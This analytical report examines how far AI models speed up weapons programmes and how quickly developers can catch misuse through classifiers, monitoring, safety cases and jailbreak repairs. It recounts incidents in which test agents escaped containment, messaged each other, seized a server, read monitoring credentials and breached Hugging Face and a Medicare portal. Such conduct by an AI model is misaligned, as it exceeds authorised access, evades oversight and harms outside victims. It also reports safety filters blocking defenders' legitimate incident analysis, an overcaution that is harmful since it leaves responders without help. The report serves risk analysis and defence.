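Most of the evidence about 2026 models comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model. As of July 2025, only one of seven developers, Anthropic, had reported an uplift trial with human participants, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon.

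In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview and found that its advice saves even experts potentially substantial time, according to *Section 2* of an independent online summary of the company's findings. "Substantial" could mean an afternoon or several months, and only a saving of months would matter much to a year-long programme. Experts who probed the model gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, described as a "force multiplier", according to the summary's *Claude Mythos Preview* page.

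In a trial of written virology protocols, Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the older Opus 4.6. A single critical failure can ruin an experiment, so both sets of plans would probably have failed at the first attempt. But someone who can keep trying has fewer errors to find in the newer model's plans. If each error takes two weeks to find and correct, those plans would save about a month.

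In a separate trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise were asked to plan a catastrophic attack. According to *CB Threat Models*, none of them produced a plan that graders considered both greatly improved by the model and credible to carry out. Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known and new weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

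In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this judgement much less clear than its earlier ones, and wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. OpenAI rates its biology model GPT-Rosalind-5.5 "High" for biological and chemical capability, one level below "Critical".

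These companies are assessing their own products, and their incentives could bias the findings either way. A low rating makes a model easier to release, while a reputation for great capability helps sell it. The thresholds are also based on what an attacker could achieve, without specifying precisely how long it would take.

### Laboratory robots

Robots could reduce the need for people with laboratory skills. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, a system that combines AI models with a two-armed robot. It grew cells about as well as people do, and growing cells is the kind of task where AI helped the novices most. In another project, a laboratory robot following instructions written by an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly in three experiments. Neither result covers every step toward a weapon, and Chan and colleagues say automated laboratories can complete only part of the cycle of design,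 building and testing.

Automation would save time mainly by running attempts in parallel. If an experiment takes a month and works one time in four, repeating it until it works takes four months on average. Running four independent attempts at once gives a 68% chance of at least one success in the first month. Each attempt still takes a month, and the four together need four months' worth of materials at the start, which makes the orders larger and possibly easier to notice.

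To automate laboratory work, an attacker must either buy a robot or rent time in someone else's automated laboratory, where the company running it could examine the work. Automation therefore reduces the number of people who might leak the plot, but it adds suppliers who might recognise it if they check their customers.

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, bought the materials or carried out unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous agent. For now, a person has to do or arrange the physical work.

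### Chemical weapons and nuclear programmes

None of the trials above tested whether AI speeds up work on chemical or nuclear weapons, so they provide no measured saving for either.

Chan and colleagues describe how researchers took an AI model built to discover medicines and used it to design toxic chemicals instead. Within hours, it listed tens of thousands of candidates. They also describe systems based on GPT-4 that planned chemical reactions and ran them on robotic equipment. But an attacker would still have to turn a candidate into a weapon, and an attacker who wants a known agent doesn't need a new design.

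Aum's chemist needed a month to make his first sample of sarin. If AI had cut that to three days, the cult's first deadly attack could have come perhaps four weeks sooner. Good engineering advice might have made more difference to the cult's failed sarin factory, but none of these studies measured how much AI helps with such a project.

The physical limits are stricter in a nuclear programme. As the Iranian estimates showed, nuclear breakout time depends largely on how much enriched uranium and how many centrifuges a state has. Once the centrifuges are running, a state with an excellent AI model still has to wait for them to enrich the uranium.

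AI might do more in the years before that, when engineers design equipment and work out why it fails. States already employ specialists for this, so Chan and colleagues expect AI to help them proportionally less than it helps others. They add that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms, because a state can combine it with staff, data and facilities.

Some evidence on nuclear uplift is probably secret. Anthropic treats radiological and nuclear risks separately from biological ones in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, and it has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on tests for these risks without publishing the results. A threat model for a nuclear programme therefore has to rely on reasoning about which stages AI could speed up, and the lack of a public figure does not justify assuming zero uplift.

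### Fewer accomplices, the same purchases

A faster programme isn't necessarily harder to catch. If the knowledge work in the 12-month example is private, like the card thieves' reading, speeding it up leaves the detection window unchanged. Halving the failed repeats saves only two months, but it shortens the detection window by the full two months.

AI could also change who gets involved. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the expertise. Until now they had to acquire it or recruit someone who had it, and recruiting risked a leak. Aum trusted so few people that it went without specialist knowledge that a chatbot could have offered.

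The table combines these effects, using the invented detection rate of 0.2% a day from earlier and a response time of a week. The calculations treat a month as 30 days and only the physical work as visible. The last row halves the detection rate because the attacker no longer needs accomplices.

| Effect of AI | Whole programme | Visible part | Interrupted | Interrupted with a 30% checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
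| None | 12 months | 8 months | 37% | 56% |
| Knowledge work ten times as fast | 8.4 months | 8 months | 37% | 56% |
| Half the failed repeats as well | 6.4 months | 6 months | 29% | 50% |
| Fewer accomplices as well | 6.4 months | 6 months | 16% | 41% |

Losing accomplices reduces protection the most even though it saves no time, and the largest time saving has no effect on protection. Halving the detection rate may understate the effect of losing accomplices, since the American terrorism data implied a fivefold gap between groups and lone actors, though mostly for simpler weapons.

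Lone actors gain information from AI but are still limited by their skills and by physical work, as Chan and colleagues note, whereas a group can divide the tasks and pay for equipment. AI can replace a chemist's advice much more easily than it can replace the hundred people who built Aum's factory. The drop in visibility from working alone is therefore most worrying for projects small enough for one person to finish.

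An attacker still has to buy materials and find premises, and checks at those points remain useful when the other steps get faster. New US rules on ordering synthetic DNA, reported by Homeland Security Newswire, could strengthen one of these checks. But an attacker who makes fewer mistakes reorders materials less often. If suppliers check every order, halving the repeat orders removes some of those checks, so the last column may be slightly too optimistic.

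Righetti's model assumes that AI help doesn't change the share of attackers who are caught or stopped. That is reasonable if most of them are caught at a checkpoint, and the loss of accomplices hardly matters because he models lone actors. But the AI help in his scenario includes operational planning, which could cover avoiding detection, so the model probably overstates the share that police would catch or stop.

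AI could make some plots easier to find. In the laboratory trial, more people in the AI group started the tasks and got further with them. If the same happened among would-be attackers, more of them would move from private reading to buying things, though many would still fail. More plots would then be visible to the police, but the police could also miss more of them.

### Does AI help the defenders as quickly?

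Governments and companies have started to pay for AI in biological defence. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. It is not yet clear how much protection the lab or the model will provide.

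Disease surveillance offers an early measurement of how much time AI can save. On 30 December 2019 HealthMap, an automated system that scans news reports, flagged the pneumonia cases in Wuhan about half an hour before ProMED, a network run by human experts. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency a month later. The authorities spent far more time deciding what to do than HealthMap had saved, though better software could find a faint signal much earlier than a person would.

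DNA screening has improved partly in response to AI. Suppliers' software had trouble recognising dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Microsoft researchers worked with the software's makers on an update, and reported in October 2025 that the updated tools flagged about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. Much of this gain restores protection that AI had weakened, and the update helps only where a supplier screens its orders and has installed it.

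Amdahl's law also limits vaccine development. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. The first volunteer received a dose about two months later, and regulators waited most of the year for results from large trials.

AI can help more before an outbreak than after one begins. Moderna could work so quickly because scientists had spent years learning how to stabilise a key protein in related viruses. Chan and colleagues describe an AI model that designed new versions of a bird flu protein, and laboratory tests confirmed that these were more stable. Work of this kind could give vaccine makers a head start on many viruses at once, but somebody has to choose the viruses, pay for the work and test the results.

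An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out if its safeguards allow the use or fail to stop it. Defensive uses usually take longer to arrive because hospitals, suppliers and regulators have to test and adopt them. However, the attacker still has months of physical work to do, and defenders can do much of their own work before an attack, such as designing vaccines, stockpiling medicines and updating screening. If they wait for the first patients, they have to do this slow work while people are falling ill.

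## How long does an AI developer have to notice and stop misuse?

An AI developer may have a chance to catch an attacker during planning, before the first purchase or break-in. Every question the attacker asks the developer's AI model goes to the developer's computers, whereas reading textbooks at home leaves no trace for outsiders.

The time a developer has to notice and stop misuse depends on how long the attacker uses the model, which may be much shorter than the attack takes to prepare and carry out. In a year-long weapons project, the attacker could ask the model questions every day or use it for a single afternoon of planning. Once the attacker has the answers, the developer can no longer withhold them, though it can still warn the police or the victim.

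In the interruption formula, the developer adds one more chance of catching the attacker. Other defenders interrupt 29% of attempts on the invented 180-day weapons pathway. If a developer independently catches half of the attackers in time, the share of attempts interrupted rises to 65%. If only half of the attackers use that developer's model, and the developer catches half of those, the share rises to 47%.

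### Blocking, reviewing, banning and repairing

Developers use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to check requests and answers as they pass. When a classifier blocks an answer, it detects and stops misuse in the same step, so there is no response time. But the classifier has to decide almost immediately and use little enough computing power to run on every request.

A developer can review stored conversations later with slower, more powerful software, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Staff can then ban the account or report its owner to the police. A ban stops further help but can't take back earlier answers, and it works much better if identity checks make it hard to open another account. The developer can also repair a safeguard that failed, which protects against anyone who might exploit the same failure.

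| Measure | Against a month-long project | Against a single session |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking in real time | Many chances to refuse help | The main chance to refuse help |
| Later review | Often early enough to stop the rest of the help | Usually too late to stop the help, but may allow a warning |
| Account ban | Removes the remaining help | Makes a repeat harder |
| Repair of a safeguard | Can take effect partway through | Protects later victims |

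### Turning effort into an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked with the UK's AISI to write *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, about a hypothetical developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm.

The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represent the pathway. It then pays skilled testers to try to get answers from the guarded model, and records how many hours they spend per answered request. It separately works out how long a banned user would need to regain access and adds that time to the testers' totals, since it doesn't ban the testers themselves.

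An uplift model then converts the hours into risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after working for time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The developer calculates the uplift by subtracting the risk without its model from the risk with the guarded model.

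Safeguards enter the calculation as delay. If an attacker makes Q requests a day and spends a total of E(r) days getting r of them past the safeguards, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

With safeguards, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and gets two a day from an unguarded model, so the project takes 50 days. If safeguards add half a day of effort per answer, it takes 100 days. Without AI, it takes 200. Suppose also that 40% of attackers would persist for at least 50 days, 15% for at least 100 and 5% for at least 200, and that everyone who persists long enough succeeds. The unguarded model then raises the success rate from 5% to 40%, and the guarded one raises it to 15%. The safeguards cut the uplift from 35 percentage points to 10, although any attacker could still succeed by persisting long enough.

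The model probably understates what safeguards do, because it counts a ban as lost time, while a report to the police could end the project. Delay can also help other defenders if the attacker's premises or purchases stay visible. With the invented detection rate of 0.2% a day and a one-week response, those defenders would interrupt 8% of 50-day projects and 17% of 100-day ones.

### A continuing signal and a month to respond

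Tests before release can miss failures that a much larger group of users later finds. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its testers working after deployment and puts their results into the uplift model to maintain a running estimate of risk. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests that paying outsiders to report failures could also supply this information. When the estimate is heading for the developer's limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

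Clymer and colleagues test a one-month response time in a simulation of the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats the safeguards for nearly every request) suddenly becomes available. The risk takes three months to pass the limit because attackers still need time to do the work. That leaves the developer about two months to notice the failure and one month to respond.

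Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month figure as arbitrary, and the three-month figure comes from example settings. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack, although news of it could well attract more. They define an "attempt" as lasting more than two weeks, so their argument doesn't cover shorter attacks. They accept that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave fast threat models as an open question.

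### Repairs in one to ten days

Anthropic's report describes safeguards that the company introduced in May 2025 for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make CBRN weapons. The company expects such people to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It says it can often repair a safeguard within one to ten days, although fixing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months.

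In Anthropic's tests, making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but putting it into service could add days. Training on variations of earlier attacks reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the share of harmless questions blocked in one advanced science set from 17.9% to 21.5%.

Anthropic also measured how much work it took to get past an earlier classifier. Of the 339 testers who obtained an answer to the first of eight forbidden questions, only four obtained answers to all eight, and they took about 50 hours on average. Fifty hours is a serious obstacle for a casual user, but it would add little more than a week of full-time work to a project lasting months. The deployed classifiers were smaller and blocked fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to get past.

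The company expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Someone who needs help throughout a 60-day project would then have it on at most 6 to 12 of those days. Someone who needs only one session could wait for the next day a jailbreak is available. Fixing jailbreaks quickly therefore gives much less protection against brief use of the model, even if the weapons project takes a year.

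Anthropic acknowledges that a user might get a useful plan in a short time and carry it out over months without AI. It thinks sustained advice would help such a person far more, so it provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis. That was reasonable for the novices it had in mind, who would run into problems along the way, but it is less convincing for someone who already has laboratory skills and is missing one idea.

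### One hundred chances to catch somebody

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that a developer can prevent biological misuse even if each safeguard is unreliable. He proposes separate access to a biology model, with passport checks, automated monitoring and human review of the most suspicious requests. A user needs many answers, so the developer has many chances to catch a request, and needs to catch only one to ban the user and call the police.

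If monitoring catches each harmful request with a probability of 5% and the attacker needs 100 answers, the chance of catching the attacker before the end is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

Human reviewers would look at only 0.1% of requests. With 200 attackers, about one would still get through. Greenblatt proposes closing the service or considerably improving the monitoring if more than three investigations are open at once.

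The chance of catching the attacker depends heavily on the number of requests. It falls to 79% with 30 requests, 40% with ten, and 5% with one. Greenblatt mentions a threat model in which 1 to 30 very good answers are enough, but he doubts that so few would help much with bioterrorism. He also says this could be a key point of disagreement.

His calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of being detected, so it overestimates the chance of catching an attacker if some users consistently escape notice. Suppose monitoring never catches 20% of attackers but catches the rest often enough to keep the average detection rate at 5% per request. It would then catch about 80% of attackers over 100 requests, and further requests would hardly raise that share.

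The time between requests also matters because reviewing a case takes time. If an attacker sends two requests a day and a ban takes a week, flagging any of the first 86 of 100 requests leads to a ban before the attacker finishes, and the developer interrupts 98.8% of attackers. If the attacker sends all 100 in one afternoon, a ban the next day is too late to stop any of them. Greenblatt suggests pausing users while reviewers examine their requests, which would remove most of the delay.

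Discovering misuse after it happens can still help stop a weapons project. If the police learn an attacker's identity the day after the attacker spends an afternoon asking an AI model questions, they may have months to act before the attacker can finish the physical work.

### Does the reasoning carry over to cyber attacks?

Much of the argument about biological misuse depends on many requests taking a long time, but an AI agent can make them in almost no time. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude carried out several operations per second at peak, a pace at which 100 requests take less than a minute. Automated monitoring still has 100 chances to notice something, but a human reviewer has almost no chance to do so before the agent moves on to later requests.

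Repairing a safeguard is also slow compared with an intrusion. In AISI's test on an undefended network, GPT-6.2 Astra's intrusions took a median of 15.4 hours, so even a one-day repair would come too late for the first victim. An automatic suspension within minutes could interrupt the attack, but the intruder may keep any access already gained. Somebody therefore has to warn the victim, who may have only hours to respond.

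Greenblatt treats cyber crime separately. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so he expects AI to cause harm mainly by making their work cheaper. To keep damage below $100 million, he suggests it might be enough to prevent more than 100,000 harmful requests. A developer could therefore tolerate a less reliable safeguard than it would need for biology.

That works out to $1,000 of damage per request, a plausible average for ordinary crime. The average doesn't hold for a worm, because a few successful sessions could produce the crucial exploit. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya alone caused about $10 billion in damage, 100 times Greenblatt's limit. His argument also assumed that AI would not be massively better than human hackers, which needs to be retested with each new model.

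Cyber requests are also harder to judge, because defenders and attackers often need the same help. In its account of the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. It aims to block the first two categories, including many routine tasks in authorised security testing, until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users. It also blocks a large share of low-risk dual-use requests as a safety margin.

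Safety filters can slow down the people responding to an attack. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face tried to use leading models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from a break-in, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, The Record reports. Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model instead, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. A threat model that includes the benefit of blocking attackers should also include any time that blocking adds to the defenders' response.

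Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks partly accounts for speed. Ratings depend partly on how much effort it takes to turn a jailbreak into a working attack and how easily attackers could find the jailbreak. They can also be higher when a fix is unlikely soon. But the scale doesn't directly compare how long the resulting attack would take with how long it would take to stop it, and a threat model needs that comparison.

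### How long detection has taken

The known cases include people misusing AI and AI agents doing things nobody had authorised. A developer can ban or report a human attacker, but when its own agents get out of control during a test, it has to stop the test, cut off their access and tell the victims.

| Case | Who or what acted | First known access | When the developer noticed | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
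| Espionage campaign | People using Claude | Not public | Mid-September 2025 | Public on 13 November 2025 |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents in tests | 11 July 2026 | 19 July, linked to the attack on 20 July | Hugging Face told on 20 July, public on 21 July |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's agents | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | Government told on 10 September 2026 |
| Anthropic's test breaches | Anthropic's models in tests | April 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | Public on 30 July 2026 |

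The espionage campaign is the only one of the four that involved human misuse. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its full extent, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims and authorities. It disclosed the campaign publicly about two months after detection.

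Anthropic gives no start date, so the time to detection is unknown. It says the sustained activity eventually exposed the attackers, which supports the idea that long campaigns are easier to catch. But in Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and two to six hours to extract a database and sort its contents. An attack on a particular victim could therefore be over within a day, even if the whole campaign lasted long enough for Anthropic to notice it. Evidence also suggested that the group had given other teams its access to victims' networks, which banning Claude accounts would not revoke.

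OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 while trying to solve a cyber security test. OpenAI says in its technical report that it noticed suspicious activity on its internal systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face had by then ended the attack, two days after detecting it. OpenAI's discovery came too late to stop the attack, though it helped to explain it.

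*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about revoking stolen login details, Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, so OpenAI took another four days to connect a public report with its own agents.

OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a test but advised that it could continue. On 5 July staff took an internal server offline after finding that agents had taken it over. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

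The first of these warnings came 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face, and the second 14 days before. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. As with the Ukrainian power companies, somebody noticed in time, but the organisation didn't act strongly enough. Shorter detection times would have made little difference unless OpenAI had also changed how its staff responded to alarms.

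Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including login details for security monitoring sensors that might have caught them. A threat model should therefore account for the possibility that an AI system gains access to the tools that monitor it.

Much of this account comes from OpenAI. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their review doesn't independently confirm the earlier warnings or the later detection. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.

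The Medicare case took longer. OpenAI notified the government 84 days after the portal, part of the US public health insurance system, was accessed. It had known about the access for between 10 and 40 of those days. Anthropic disclosed its test breaches, which affected three organisations, three to four months after the first one. Detection came before disclosure, so it took at most that long.

These delays are poor evidence of how quickly developers catch customers who misuse their models. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and says the protections on its public products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. However, a developer controls the computers in its own tests and can stop every agent at once. That should be easier than tracing a customer who uses several accounts, yet OpenAI took more than a week to recognise what had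 happened.

### When anyone can download the model

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Users can run the model on private computers, so the developer cannot see their requests, has no accounts to ban, and cannot force a fix onto copies people already have. Its last reliable chance to prevent misuse is before it publishes the weights. The developer of a closed model is in the same position if somebody steals the weights.

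Companies that run open models for customers can still monitor them, but an attacker doesn't have to use those companies. Greenblatt says his proposals don't help with open models. Suppliers, police and network defenders can still notice the attack, but the developer's contribution to the interruption formula falls to zero.

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The open model GLM-5.2 lagged by up to seven months in AISI's simulated corporate network, which suggests that the lag for individual skills can differ from that average.

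So monitoring a closed model may prevent misuse of a given capability for only a few months. An attacker with a year-long project could wait for an open model or switch to one partway through. An open model would also change the uplift calculation. In the invented example, a guarded model raised the success rate from 5% to 15%. If an equally capable open model appeared, 40% of attackers could succeed without the guarded one. The guarded model's uplift would fall to zero while the overall danger rose, and a developer measuring only its own model's uplift would miss the increase.

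### A four-month head start

A developer can use the period before open release to help defenders. Halstead and Righetti asked cyber security experts and experienced forecasters about a plan that does this. Vetted defenders (Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three organisations that search for software flaws) get an unrestricted model for four months, while the public gets a guarded version. Anyone can then download the unrestricted model.

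The median expert and the median forecaster both thought that either this four-month delay or keeping the model permanently closed and guarded would lower the risk of a worm causing more than $10 billion in damage, compared with immediate open release. Respondents disagreed widely about how much either policy would help. Several doubted that four months was enough, and some argued that the eventual open release would cancel much of the benefit. The survey was small and took place before Claude Mythos Preview, so it is better evidence about the arguments than about the size of the effect.

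The time needed to install patches helps explain the doubts about four months. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users of widely used software install a patch within two weeks to three months. That would leave defenders between one month and about three and a half months to find the flaws and write the patches. The remaining 10% of users would still be exposed when the unrestricted model became public.

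Unpatched users could then have very little time. Halstead and Righetti cite a test in which Mythos produced its first working exploit 31 minutes after a Windows patch became available. They think AI's longer-term effect on the risk of worms is ambiguous, partly because developers can use AI to find flaws before they release new software, which favours defenders. But Halstead and Righetti estimate that this benefit would start to appear around 6 to 12 months after the tools became available, at least two months after the head start had ended.
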